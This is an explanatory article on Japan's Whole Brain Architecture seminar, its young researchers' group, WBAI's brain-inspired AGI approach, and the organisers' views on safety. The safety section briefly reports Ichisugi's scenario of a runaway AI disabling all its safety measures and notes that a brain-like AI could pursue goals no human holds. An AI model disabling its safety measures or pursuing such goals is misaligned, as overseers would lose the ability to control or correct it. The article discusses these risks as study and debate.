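# The Whole Brain Architecture seminar and young researchers' group in Japan

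## How the seminar and the young researchers' group began and how they work

The Whole Brain Architecture seminar (全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会, where 勉強会 means "study group") is a Japanese series of public lectures on building general artificial intelligence by learning from the brain. Three AI researchers, Hiroshi Yamakawa, Yutaka Matsuo and Yuji Ichisugi, started it in Tokyo in 2013. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit organisation founded in 2015 and chaired by Yamakawa, later took it over. In 2014, students and early-career researchers from the audience formed the young researchers' group (全脳アーキテクチャ若手の会), called "WBA Future Leaders" in an English WBAI presentation.

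Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the range of tasks a person can, including ones its designers did not foresee. A program that only plays shogi is not AGI, however well it plays. Yamakawa (2017), in *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ*, a lecture for a Kobe University course, described AGI as AI that learns varied tasks as flexibly as people do, and called it a dream almost as old as the computer. Ichisugi (2014), in *全脳アーキテクチャの解明を足がかりとした汎用人工知能の実現可能性*, reached the same idea by considering the labour market. Japan's ageing population and limited resources hold down its productivity. Machines could make up some of the loss, but they would have to do jobs that people had assumed only people could do.

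The whole brain architecture approach is one proposal for building human-like AGI from machine-learning modules arranged according to the structure of the whole brain. The seminar exists to find and train people who could do this.

### The founders and the first meeting

All three founders came from computing. Yamakawa received a doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 1992 for work on neural-network models of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Yamakawa then joined Fujitsu Laboratories and worked on projects ranging from concept learning to educational games and computer shogi. In the 2017 lecture, Yamakawa recalled hoping in the 1990s to combine reinforcement learning with many-layered neural networks, but this could not be done in one learning system at the time, and in the 2000s Yamakawa was unable to do such basic research. Ichisugi worked on programming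 languages at the national laboratory that became the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), and switched in 2005 to computational neuroscience, the study of the brain as an information-processing system. Matsuo, at the University of Tokyo, studied the web, AI and business models. These biographies appear in *第26回 WBA勉強会* (2019), an announcement of the seminar's 26th meeting published on game-creators.jp, a site for game developers. It also reprints the founders' original statement and the programmes of the first 25 meetings.

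Yamakawa had already tried a smaller version of the idea in academia, running a session on brain science and AI with Koji Morikawa of Panasonic at the conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The session was meant to bring brain research into AI and AI into brain research. Yamakawa and Morikawa (2013) reported in the society's journal that November that its third year had 17 papers, the most so far, and an audience of 40 to 60. The subjects ranged from brain-wave sensors and neuromarketing to cognitive architectures, which are overall designs for a thinking system. Only a few of the papers were related to general AI.

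The seminar had a narrower aim and a wider audience. In a statement headed December 2013, the founders proposed to treat each specialised organ of the brain as the simplest possible machine learner, and then to join the learners into one architecture. They thought the time was right because knowledge of the brain had accumulated, computers had become faster and deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) had made a breakthrough. They also expected an international race to begin soon, and had in mind a roadmap that would deliver the technology by the first half of the 2020s. For that, they wrote, many more researchers and engineers would have to join, and they would need a fair understanding of neuroscience and its neighbouring fields as well as information technology.

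The lectures were a recruiting effort from the beginning. In his slides from January 2014, which are on AIST's website, Ichisugi set out the goal of a machine that can do the same tasks as a human, then asked listeners whether they would like to become pioneers of such research.

The first meeting had a bolder title than the conference session, referring to a "superintelligence" beyond the fusion of machine learning and neuroscience. About 100 people came. Ichisugi, Matsuo and Yamakawa gave the talks themselves, on the unsolved problems of AI, the main organs of the brain and the fastest route to human-level AI.

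Sources differ on when the seminar began. A WBAI presentation from 2017 puts the start in October 2013. Ichisugi (2022), in *第37回 全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会*, lists the early meetings with dates, speakers and attendance, starting in December 2013. The heading on the founders' statement matches that date. December is much better supported. October may be when the three founders decided to go ahead, but that is a guess.

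### Dwango and WBAI

Dwango, the company behind the video site Niconico, did not found the seminar, although Yamakawa directed its AI laboratory for years and its name appears on later announcements. The laboratory opened only in 2014, and Ichisugi's list places Yamakawa at Fujitsu Laboratories for the first meeting, the third in April 2014 and the fourth that June. At least four meetings therefore took place before Yamakawa moved to Dwango.

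WBAI followed in 2015 and gave the seminar a legal body and corporate supporters. The founding corporate members were Dwango, Toyota, Panasonic, Toshiba and a firm called IP Partners. In return, members got their logos on WBAI's website and priority places at its events. Yamakawa chaired WBAI while holding a post at Dwango's laboratory, and both affiliations appear on the title page of the 2017 lecture and in the conference programme entry for Yamakawa (2018). Dwango was thus a later backer of the seminar, but an important one because it employed the chair of WBAI, which ran the lectures.

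The seminar became one of WBAI's several activities. WBAI also ran hackathons, in which teams build software within a time limit. The seminar's 23rd meeting, on reinforcement learning in the brain, also served as the briefing for the fourth hackathon.

### Attendance and pace

The audience more than doubled between the first meeting and the second, a month later. Ichisugi gives these approximate figures for the first nine:

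| Meeting | Date | Subject | Where the speakers worked | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2013 | Aims of the seminar | AIST, University of Tokyo, Fujitsu Laboratories | 100 |
| 2 | January 2014 | Cerebral cortex and deep learning | AIST, University of Tsukuba, Preferred Infrastructure | 250 |
| 3 | April 2014 | Hippocampus and robot map-making | Future University Hakodate, AIST, Fujitsu Laboratories | 200 |
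| 4 | June 2014 | Kansai edition | AIST, University of Tokyo, Fujitsu Laboratories, NICT, RIKEN | 100 |
| 5 | July 2014 | Decision-making | AIST, Nara Women's University, Google Japan | 200 |
| 6 | July 2014 | Integrated architectures | Fuji Xerox, Tamagawa University, National Institute of Informatics | 170 |
| 7 | September 2014 | Emotion | Tamagawa University, Kyoto University, Jikei University, AGI (a company) | 200 |
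| 8 | November 2014 | Learning from time series | Yamaguchi University, University of Electro-Communications, Waseda University | 200 |
| 9 | February 2015 | Representation learning | University of Tokyo, AIST, Ritsumeikan University | 200 |

That adds up to about 1,600 attendances in fifteen months, though many must have been the same people coming back. This was a large following for a specialist subject in 2014. Yamakawa and Morikawa had been pleased to get 60 people at the conference session they ran. The two smallest audiences were at the first meeting and the fourth, which repeated the first meeting's programme in the Kansai region around Osaka. Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN planned the fourth meeting.

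The founders soon stopped giving most of the lectures. At least one of them spoke at each of the first five meetings, but none spoke at the sixth through ninth. By then the seminar had come closer to its stated purpose of having people from separate disciplines address the same question in front of a mixed audience. The 21st meeting, on reasoning, is the clearest example. The programme in game-creators.jp labels the talk on the prefrontal cortex "brain science", the talk on how people reason "cognitive science", and the talk on Bayesian networks, a way of calculating with probabilities, "artificial intelligence".

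The organisers learned from the meetings too. In slides from May 2015, also at AIST, Ichisugi listed the benefits of a year and a half of meetings. Near the top was an understanding of how the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, resembles and differs from the software a robot uses to map a room while tracking its own position. The third meeting had covered this subject.

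Later seminars moved further from machine learning. One covered aphasia and dyslexia, another covered analogue and quantum computing, and the 25th covered computational psychiatry, which uses models of the brain's computations to explain mental illness. None of the 25 titles mentions safety or ethics.

The seminar met less often over time, though it never stopped for long in its first decade. The first nine meetings were a little under two months apart. The seminar had held 11 meetings by August 2015 and 19 by July 2017, or about one every three months between those dates, and the 26th followed in March 2019. From then until the 37th meeting in February 2023, the average gap was more than four months.

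### An evening at the seminar: the 26th meeting

The 26th meeting is an example of how the seminar worked once WBAI was in charge. According to the announcement, published a month ahead, it was to run from six to nine in the evening on Wednesday 20 March 2019, at Panasonic's laboratory in Ginza, central Tokyo. WBAI was to host it, with Panasonic as sponsor, an education ministry project on whole-brain simulation and brain-like AI as co-host, and support from Dwango.

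There were 100 places. General and student places were free, but the organisers expected more applicants than seats and drew lots for them nine days beforehand. People could avoid the draw by paying 500 yen for a seat near the front, which went towards the speakers' fees, or 3,500 yen (1,500 for students) for a place that included the reception afterwards. Both kinds of paid place were first come, first served. People could also avoid the draw by volunteering to help, which gave them access to the video recordings as well. The organisers recommended the reception because most speakers came to it, and said that people who were interested but understood hardly anything were welcome.

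The theme was the free energy principle, the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce the brain's prediction errors. The organisers hoped it might suggest a single objective for an AI that has to do many different tasks. Shigeyuki Oba of Kyoto University, who chaired the programme, was to introduce the subject. Takatsune Kumada of Kyoto University would then speak for 45 minutes on decisions that have no right answer. After five minutes reserved for a corporate member of WBAI, Toshio Inui of Otemon Gakuin University would speak for an hour and a half on emotion and computational psychiatry. Takahashi would close the event.

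Most of the evening, then, was lecture, and at a fairly demanding level. Discussion had to wait for the reception at half past nine.

Eleven named people shared the jobs, from booking the speakers to carrying the microphones. None of the three founders was among them, although the announcement still listed all three as organisers. Morikawa, Yamakawa's partner in the 2013 conference session, helped to arrange the venue. By its sixth year the seminar could evidently run with volunteers and borrowed rooms, without its founders on the platform, which may largely explain why it lasted.

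### The young researchers' group

Masahiko Osawa, who founded the young researchers' group, was an undergraduate at Keio University and wanted to build Doraemon, the robot cat of the Japanese comic and cartoon. Osawa tells the story in Juku's *日本が世界に誇る「HAI」のテクノロジーで人に寄り添う「ドラえもんを本気でつくる」* (2026), an interview in a Keio University magazine. Adults had laughed at the ambition when Osawa was a child, and Osawa had learned to hide it and to see it as a project to work on alone. But at Keio, Osawa spent three years avoiding technology outside the required classes, joined clubs, took part-time jobs, and came to believe that building a Doraemon would require many collaborators.

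Osawa went back to research in the fourth year. One stimulus was a talk by Yamakawa at an AI symposium at Keio. Osawa began attending the seminar, met AI researchers there, and set up the group around the younger people in the audience. The magazine dates this to the summer of that year, which was 2014, since Osawa graduated in 2015. The seminar was then about six to nine months old.

Besides people from AI, Osawa mentions neuroscientists, psychologists and designers among the members. This is a wider mixture than the seminar's founders had called for. The designers suit Osawa's purpose better than the founders', because a Doraemon has to be likeable as well as clever. The group kept its ties to the parent seminar, whose tenth meeting, a survey of the state of the whole project in 2015, included a report on the group's activities.

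The interview and the seminar's programmes contain no information about the group's size, whether it had branches outside Tokyo, or whether it held any session of its own on ethics or safety. It is also unclear when the group last met. Osawa talks about founding it and then turns to other topics, so the interview is not evidence that the group was still active in 2026 or that it had closed.

In June 2018, Osawa, then a doctoral student at Keio, spoke in the same conference session as Yamakawa and Takahashi, presenting work co-written with a researcher from the games company Square Enix and others. Osawa finished the doctoral course in 2020 and went straight to Nihon University, took charge of a new research centre there that December and became an associate professor in 2023. Osawa now works on human-agent interaction, the study of how people and robots or software agents work together. Osawa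 still means to build Doraemon and has set the project's end for 2044, thirty years after Osawa's fourth year at Keio.

The group thus helped to start at least one research career, Osawa's, which took a direction the seminar had not planned. The seminar's founders had set out to make a machine that could do human work. Osawa draws on neuroscience and studies the hippocampus, but wants a robot that people feel has a heart and that they will help when it struggles, which lowers the technical requirements.

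### What still runs

The 37th meeting, on the circuits of the cerebral cortex, was held in February 2023 and is the latest with a firm date. Ichisugi chaired the programme and gave the introductory talk, and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji of Waseda University and Hideaki Shimazaki of Kyoto University gave the other talks. One of Ichisugi's slides has the year as 2022, evidently a misprint, since the same slides mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not release until November 2022. Later meetings may well have taken place.

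On that occasion Ichisugi looked back over ten years. In 2013 the founders had hoped the seminar would train many people who could properly understand both the brain and AI, but according to one slide, it had become clear that few people can do so. Ichisugi linked this shortage to WBAI's work on Brain Reference Architecture, a standard format for describing brain anatomy and hypothesised functions that serves as a design specification for software. With such a specification, a programmer would need to know less neuroscience. Ichisugi still urged anyone who could to keep learning both subjects.

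WBAI has continued as a research organisation. On 30 May 2025 four of its researchers, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025), presented work at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, where Yamakawa had run sessions on the brain and AI before the seminar existed. Yamakawa, by then at the University of Tokyo, had helped to organise the 2025 session. Tawatsuji, the Waseda speaker of 2023, now listed WBAI and the University of Tokyo as affiliations. Another of the four, Naoya Arakawa, had handled social media for the 26th seminar. Ichisugi spoke in the same session, so two of the three founders were still working on brain-like AGI.

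That pairing was about to end. Ichisugi announced plans to retire in March 2026, at the end of Japan's 2025 fiscal year, in the slides for the talk *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* (Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025).

Three international workshops, held in July 2024, February 2025 and November 2025, are the closest thing to a successor to the seminar, but it is unclear whether the organisers intended them as one. Free evening lectures in Japanese, open to people with almost no understanding of the subject, serve a different purpose from international workshops, so the workshops could flourish even if the lectures stopped.

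## The case for building general AI from the brain, and the doubts

An AGI would probably have to combine many computing methods, including several kinds of machine learning, and there are far too many possible combinations to try. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) proposed narrowing the search to designs that resemble the brain, since the brain is a working example of general intelligence. Yamakawa accepted that machine intelligence need not obey biological limits, but saw imitating the brain as a faster way to find a design that works.

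The approach rests on the hypothesis that each part of the brain does a job researchers can define, that a machine learner could do the same job, and that learners connected in the same pattern as the brain's parts would together match or exceed human abilities. The brain already provides a working division of general intelligence into parts. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yamakawa said that people cannot divide general intelligence by hand, because it comes from many connected features that learning produces.

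Ichisugi thought by January 2014 that most parts of the brain had at least a rough model. Ichisugi's (2014) slides for the second seminar, *大脳皮質と Deep Learning*, paired the brain's main organs with learning methods. Ichisugi matched the basal ganglia, which help to select actions, with reinforcement learning, and the hippocampus with a network that recalls a whole memory from a piece of it. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, had several candidates. Ichisugi put question marks after the guesses for the prefrontal cortex and the language areas. The next job was to model how the organs work together.

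Ichisugi compared this to taking hints from birds to build a good aeroplane. The same slides end with a warning that simply copying the brain would probably not give good performance.

### How the approach differs from copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is a different plan: copying the brain's physical processes in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original does. Yamakawa thought this could well produce human-like intelligence if science fully understood the processes involved. But nobody can yet record the activity of a whole brain finely enough, and even a perfect recording would not show what each process is for. Ichisugi also told the 37th seminar that emulation was far off, because much of what happens at the smallest scales is complicated and poorly understood.

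Yamakawa instead chose a middle level of detail. Large regions such as the hippocampus are too coarse to guide a programmer, while modeling the chemistry inside each neuron would make the design too complex and require too much computation. The smallest unit in the whole brain architecture approach is therefore the "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of the same type in the same region.

Building a software module for each part of the brain takes much less data and computing power than emulating a brain, but it requires knowing what each part does, which emulation would not. Any wrong guess about a part's function ends up in the software.

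### What the lectures covered

The early programme followed the plan fairly closely, with subjects ranging from the cortex and deep learning to emotion and sequence learning. Most of these subjects gave neuroscientists and programmers a shared problem.

At the second meeting, Ichisugi traced deep learning to a brain model, Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980, which recognised handwritten characters and was based on what researchers then knew about the visual cortex. In both the cortex and a deep network, higher levels combine more inputs and represent more complex and abstract things. *Similarities and differences between the cerebral cortex and Deep Learning* (Ichisugi, 2013), presented at a conference the year before, made a similar comparison and suggested that features found only in the brain might improve deep learning.

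One such feature is that the areas of the cortex differ greatly. Along one visual pathway, for example, an early area represents an object's position relative to the retina, a later one relative to the body, and a still later one relative to the surroundings. Ichisugi thought that evolution had built suitable wiring and assumptions into each area, and that engineers might gain by doing the same. In support, Ichisugi cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem, so good performance depends on knowledge of the problem.

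The other two speakers were Sakai of the University of Tsukuba, who talked about how the visual cortex separates a figure from its background, and Tokui of the company Preferred Infrastructure, who talked about the current state of deep learning. Yamakawa then chaired a panel on how AI could acquire useful representations, how to test models of the cortex, and what deep learning could not yet do.

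The theme of the 14th meeting, on 18 May 2016, was models of the cortex that go beyond deep learning. The organisers wrote in their report, excerpted on Hatena Bookmark, that deep learning could already stand in for the cortex and that they hoped recent neuroscience would take AI further.

The local circuits of the cortex look much alike everywhere, yet they learn to see, move and speak. Yamakawa, Arakawa and Takahashi, in *Towards the cortical master algorithm for whole brain architecture*, wrote that the approach needed one algorithm with the same versatility, but that nobody had settled its specifications. A single algorithm is compatible with Ichisugi's point that areas differ, if each area runs it with its own connections and settings.

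### Ichisugi's model: the cortex as a Bayesian network

Ichisugi's candidate for the common algorithm is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows that usually run from causes to effects. Each quantity is a node with a probability for every state it could be in. When evidence arrives, neighbouring nodes exchange messages and update their probabilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl described this procedure, called belief propagation, in 1988.

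At the 37th seminar, Ichisugi gave the central formula as:

BEL(x) = αλ(x)π(x)

Here x is one possible state of a node. The term π(x) is the probability of that state given information from the nodes above, such as context. The term λ(x) measures how well the state fits the evidence from below. BEL(x) is the resulting belief, and α scales the beliefs so they add up to 1.

Suppose a program has to decide whether a round mark is the letter O or the digit 0. The surrounding text suggests a letter, so π is 0.7 for the letter and 0.3 for the digit. The shape of the mark suggests a digit, so λ is 0.2 for the letter and 0.8 for the digit. Multiplying π by λ gives 0.14 for the letter and 0.24 for the digit, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by 0.38 gives beliefs of about 0.37 for the letter and 0.63 for the digit. The program still favors the digit, but without the context its belief in the digit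 would have been 0.8.

The node then sends messages in both directions. Before it sends its belief down to a lower node, it divides out that node's contribution so that the same evidence does not count twice. If all the evidence about the mark came from one lower node, this division leaves the original 0.7 and 0.3, after scaling.

Ichisugi then matched the calculation to the anatomy of the cortex, which has six layers. Layer 3 sends signals up to higher areas, and layer 5 sends signals down to lower ones. Ichisugi interprets the upward signals as intermediate results and the downward signals as final ones. Belief propagation has a similar asymmetry, because a node can work out its upward message before it has a final belief but needs that belief to work out its downward message. In 2007 Ichisugi published a match between the six layers and an approximate version of the algorithm, and in 2023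 showed a second version, which is still unpublished.

Both systems can also work through local exchanges, without a central clock, and learn by Hebb's rule, under which a connection grows stronger when one neuron makes another fire. Deep learning usually relies on backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through the network. Ichisugi noted that researchers do not believe the brain does this.

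All this is still a hypothesis. Ichisugi described the cortex as "probably" some kind of Bayesian network. A resemblance to the cortex's layers is fairly weak evidence, because a flexible algorithm can often fit six layers in more than one way, as Ichisugi's two versions show.

Working software would be better evidence, but the results are limited. In 2014 Ichisugi reported that a four-layer Bayesian network recognised about 92% of handwritten digits in a standard test. A very simple one-layer network recognised 88%, and the best deep-learning system scored above 99%. In slides from October 2015, Ichisugi hoped to bring a cortex model close to practical use in five years. More than seven years later, Ichisugi's model, BESOM, was unfinished. Ichisugi said research on Bayesian models of the cortex had stalled because large simulations were difficult.

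### The doubt from inside

In a ten-year retrospective at the 37th seminar, Ichisugi wrote that self-described brain-inspired AI had fizzled, naming Jeff Hawkins, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio. Ichisugi said the successful methods were not very brain-like, including stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network through many small corrections; the Transformer, the network design behind most large language models; and diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise.

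Two of the three names are debatable. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Yamakawa described in 2021 as drawing on the brain at a fairly abstract level, and its game-playing programs were very successful. Bengio helped to develop deep learning, which Ichisugi had traced back to a model of the visual cortex. Loose inspiration from the brain had therefore done rather well, while close imitation had produced little. This is a bigger problem for the whole brain architecture approach than for brain-inspired AI in general, because programmers using that approach are meant to follow the brain's wiring.

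In *人的資本/Human Intelligenceと脳模倣型人工知能/Neuromorphic AI*, a discussion paper from a Japanese economic research institute, Chuma, Imai and Kurokawa (2017) contrasted thriving AI based on big data with brain-imitating AI that had trouble reaching practical use. They still expected brain-imitating AI to become the main kind in the medium to long term. According to Ichisugi, this shift had not begun by 2023.

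The success of language models also weakens Yamakawa's argument about the number of possible designs. In 2021 Yamakawa expected that developers who kept tuning systems for limited problems would struggle to build one that could solve unfamiliar problems. But the developers of language models got a good deal of flexibility by training one general design on a huge amount of text, and they did not need a map of the brain to choose that design. Ichisugi acknowledged some of this, saying that ChatGPT and other large models were beginning to reproduce the cortex's ability to recall one kind of information from another, but suspected that human intelligence was still very different.

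Ichisugi said the attempts might have failed because the people involved did not understand both the brain and AI deeply and broadly enough. The last slide suggests that anyone with that understanding should be able to build a human-like AGI. This claim is difficult to disprove, because one can always blame a failure on insufficient understanding, and it would take a success to support it.

Another possible defence is that brain-like AGI is worth having even if another approach produces AGI first. Yamakawa said in 2017 that such a system would be easier for people to communicate with. The journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) has published an article on the "enduring value" of AGI modelled on the human brain in an "era of universal intelligence". Judging by the title, its case does not depend on brain-like AGI being built first.

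### Brain Reference Architecture

WBAI addresses the shortage of people who know both fields with Brain Reference Architecture (BRA), which splits the work between neuroscience experts and programmers. A BRA has two linked diagrams. One shows anatomy, with groups of neurons as points and the bundles of fibres between them as arrows. The other is a proposed software design, in which each component corresponds to a group of neurons and each link to a fibre connection. In Yamakawa's example from the basal ganglia, one component calculates the value of possible actions and corresponds to part of the striatum. Another calculates the difference between expected and actual reward and corresponds to a group of cells that release dopamine. The software design represents the dopamine signal as an error signal, which carries this difference.

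For most of the brain, nobody knows the right software design. Neuroscientists usually look for activity that tracks something recognisable, such as a reward or an animal's location, but in much of the brain the signals are too mixed for this. Yamakawa's alternative, the Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID) method, starts from the wiring:

1. Map the anatomy of a region and decide what the region as a whole does.
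2. List as many ways as possible of dividing that job among its circuits.
3. Reject the designs that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI)'s *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) advises designers to pick a reasonably large brain region, since too many designs would fit the wiring of a small one. Several candidates may still remain after step 3, and WBAI accepts designs that contradict each other. This is reasonable given the state of neuroscience, but programmers must then choose one design or build several.

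Programmers begin with simple rule-based versions of all the components, then replace them one at a time with machine-learning ones. This makes it easier to see which component is causing a problem. They can also compare the finished program with the brain, for instance by disabling a component and checking whether the effects resemble those of a brain injury.

The shared map matters most when teams combine their work. Two programs for different tasks may have nothing obvious in common, but if both contain a component for the same brain circuit, developers know which components to merge. Yamakawa expected merging and tuning to take up most of the later work. The approach depends on these steps to turn a collection of single-task programs into a general system, but in 2021 they were still only planned.

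Yamakawa's roadmap had four milestones: a wiring diagram for almost the whole brain, software designs to match it, integrated software, and finally a search for AGI by running and improving that software in a virtual world. Yamakawa said something might still be missing when all the parts worked together, but expected that developers would then be able to identify it.

WBAI had wiring data for the entire brain by April 2024, when it revised the guide, so it had at least an initial version of the first milestone. The map combines data on the cortex from humans and other primates with data on the regions beneath it, mainly from rodents. Designers may also add "makeshift" circuits where they cannot find anatomical support.

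Researchers worked on the second milestone region by region. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa, 2021) used BRA to design a model of the hippocampus and its surroundings. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to a model of the whole brain, aimed at robots. A University of Tokyo publication list for 2023 includes a paper on building and testing a hippocampal model, and another on giving language models richer emotional interactions, guided by the amygdala, a region involved in fear and motivation.

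The group also tried to speed up the reading of neuroscience papers. In 2023, Yuta Ashihara, Yamakawa and others built a database tool that uses dialogue prompts to extract descriptions of brain connections, according to another University of Tokyo list. In *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain*, Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) outlined steps towards automating the development of brain-inspired software. If automation works, it would ease the shortage of experts more than seminars could.

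*Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, a dataset published in January 2025, is an example of a finished BRA. Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues drew on seven publications to describe the standard six-layer circuit of the cortex, and proposed that the circuit keeps track of a changing situation from noisy evidence. In their account, layer 4 turns incoming signals into evidence, layer 3 predicts what will happen next, and one group of cells in layer 5 turns the prediction into a prior expectation. Another group in layer 5 holds the result of combining that expectation with the evidence. The combining step uses the same multiplication and scaling as Ichisugi's formula, and both accounts put the final result in layer 5. They differ on layer 3, which sends intermediate results upwards in Ichisugi's account.

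Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledged that published anatomy underreports the connections to inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells. From the known connections, they selected the ones they needed for their calculation. The dataset is therefore a set of hypotheses for experimenters to test, and it does not demonstrate that software built from it would work well.

The project drew some outside interest. More than 100 people attended the first of the three international workshops, held online, according to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *[Call for Data & Paper] 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024). For the second, WBAI invited researchers to submit BRA data for peer review and publication. Tawatsuji and Yamakawa organised the third at ICONIP (2025), a neural-network conference in Okinawa, which also hosted a tutorial on designing brain-like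 AI software. By then the project had produced maps, designs, tools and models of particular brain regions, but these do not amount to the integrated software of the third milestone.

### The 2030 estimate

When the Future of Life Institute asked in April 2017 about the odds of human-level AGI within ten years, Yamakawa said it might come soon and gave 2030 as the average estimate of people involved in WBAI. The interview does not include the number of people or the range of their answers. Ichisugi had been more cautious in 2015, suggesting, with a question mark, that a machine with human-like intelligence was 20 to 30 years away, which would mean 2035 to 2045.

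Predicting AGI by 2030 looks much less bold in late 2026 than it did in 2017. General-purpose AI models can write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks with little help. But their developers did not build them from modules connected like those of the brain, so if AGI does arrive by 2030, it will probably come from a different approach from WBAI's.

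## What the organisers argued about safety and society

The founders thought about the consequences of AGI from the start, but they seldom discussed them at the seminar. Most of their arguments appear in interviews, papers and talks outside it, and most of those are Yamakawa's.

### At the seminar

In his slides for the first meeting, Yamakawa discussed the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond what people can predict. The slides for the fourth meeting described an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents".

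Yamakawa also described the ecosystem in the 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He said augmented humans and various public AIs would form a society that balances the happiness of all people against the survival of humankind. Nobody could fully understand this society, but people would still control its basic directions and share out its wealth. People can direct something without understanding how it works, but they have to be able to see what it is doing. If the ecosystem is too complex to understand, they may be unable to tell whether it is following their directions.

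In the same interview, Yamakawa said that a human-level AGI could work as an AI researcher, and that large numbers of them working day and night would greatly speed up progress. Yamakawa thought it was not at all too early for safety work and wanted several methods of calculating the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### The event planned for March 2020

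WBAI planned at least one event entirely about the distant future. On 12 December 2019 Yamakawa suggested on social media that the singularity might mark the limit of evolution's strategy of having independent agents diversify and compete locally. Kazuo Okanoya, who studies the evolution of language, and others replied that they had been reaching a similar view. The science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase joined the discussion, and Hiroshi Nakagawa proposed an event. WBAI's announcement, excerpted on Hatena Bookmark, gave the title as "The end of biological evolution and the world after the singularity" and the date as 19 March 2020.

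It is unclear whether the event took place. Organisers across Japan were cancelling public gatherings that month because of Covid-19, so this one may well have been cancelled or postponed. It was probably not one of the numbered meetings in the lecture series, because the announcement calls it a セミナー ("seminar") and not a 勉強会 ("study meeting"), the word in the series' name.

In a later preprint, Yamakawa argued that life would have a better chance of lasting if it moved from an organic society to a digital one. Humanity would survive as part of this, "in its information and activities", though many people would not regard that as survival. Yamakawa had expressed a related view in 2017, describing it as very personal: "surviving intelligence" was worth preserving, and people might one day value the survival of intelligence above that of the human race.

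### Would a brain-like AI be safer?

The organisers made their main safety argument for brain-like AI outside the seminar. In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa said that a brain-like design would make communication easier and human behaviour and values easier to build in. Naoya Arakawa of WBAI gave a similar reason at a conference in October 2019. In the slides, *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Arakawa (2019) suggested that a similar "constitution" would give people and machines a common background. Arakawa put question marks after both expected benefits, easier understanding and easier communication.

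The doubt about communication was reasonable. Millions of people now talk to language models, so an AI does not need to be brain-like to hold an ordinary conversation. Good communication is also a weak guarantee of safety, since swindlers are often very easy to talk to.

Brain-likeness might be more useful for understanding what happens inside a system. If each component corresponds to a known brain circuit, engineers have a starting point for interpreting its activity. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, argues more broadly that neuroscientists have spent decades studying complex networks, and that researchers are now applying methods inspired by that work to artificial ones. But those methods can help with ordinary neural networks too, so the extra benefit of a brain-like design depends on whether its components are labelled correctly. WBAI's maps assign functions to circuits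 partly by hypothesis, and a component labelled "amygdala" could learn to do something quite different from what its designers expected.

The step from a human-like brain to human-like values is the weakest in the argument. People have much the same brain architecture but disagree strongly about values. What a brain learns to want also depends on what it finds rewarding, which a wiring diagram does not determine. Steven Byrnes, who writes on the safety of brain-like AGI, has made this the centre of a long series of posts. According to a summary published with *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, such systems will have explicit reward functions, the rules that score how well things are going, and nobody has worked out how to design them safely. On that view, a system could learn the way a cortex does and still pursue goals that no human would have.

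### Copying human faults

Arakawa acknowledged in slides that some humans are "really bad" and some are mentally ill, and that an AI imitating people might turn out the same way. Arakawa argued that simulating people would help researchers understand the badness and then control it in AI. Simulating mental illness might likewise lead to treatments. Simulated humans might also help explain machine-learning systems, which are generally black boxes.

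These replies are hopeful, as Arakawa acknowledges with the word "hopefully". Understanding a fault does not always make it possible to remove it, as the history of psychiatry shows. Researchers who want to study human badness in a simulation must also first build a system that has it, which is tolerable in a small model but much less so in one cleverer than they are.

At a 2015 Tokyo event on the singularity, organised by the magazine WIRED, Ichisugi gave a talk on the risks and safety of human-like AI. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), an article in the advertising group Dentsu's online magazine Dentsu-ho, covered the talk. Ichisugi said that in the short term AI is only a tool, and the risk comes from people who use it for weapons, crime or domination. In the medium term, a runaway AI more intelligent than people might disable all its safety measures. Arakawa's plan to control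 the badness would then work only until the AI disabled the controls.

Ichisugi considered whether AI could succeed humanity in the long term if people degenerated or died out. He concluded that it could not, because artificial things lack the resilience of living organisms and would probably perish. He therefore argued that people had to keep mastering and using AI. Yamakawa later reached a very different conclusion.

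### Open development and Yamakawa's bamboo spears

WBAI's mission was to develop AGI openly, as a public good for all humankind. When the newspaper Nikkei reported that WBAI would open its AI to people taking part in the research, WBAI published a correction saying that its policy was, as a rule, to make the technology fully public.

Yamakawa's own account of existential risk is a strong argument against that policy. In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa contrasted a large field of people armed only with bamboo spears, who are very unlikely to wipe each other out, with a very small room containing bombs, where anyone who sets one off brings everyone close to annihilation. Yamakawa said that ten people in the room could watch and trust one another, but that ten billion people, each able to destroy everyone, were beyond imagining. Defences also improve, but Yamakawa thought the power to destroy humanity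 would inevitably be ahead of them at times.

Yamakawa feared that AGI could help people make weapons. If it could, publishing it would make that help available to everyone, and withdrawing it later would be nearly impossible because anyone could keep a copy.

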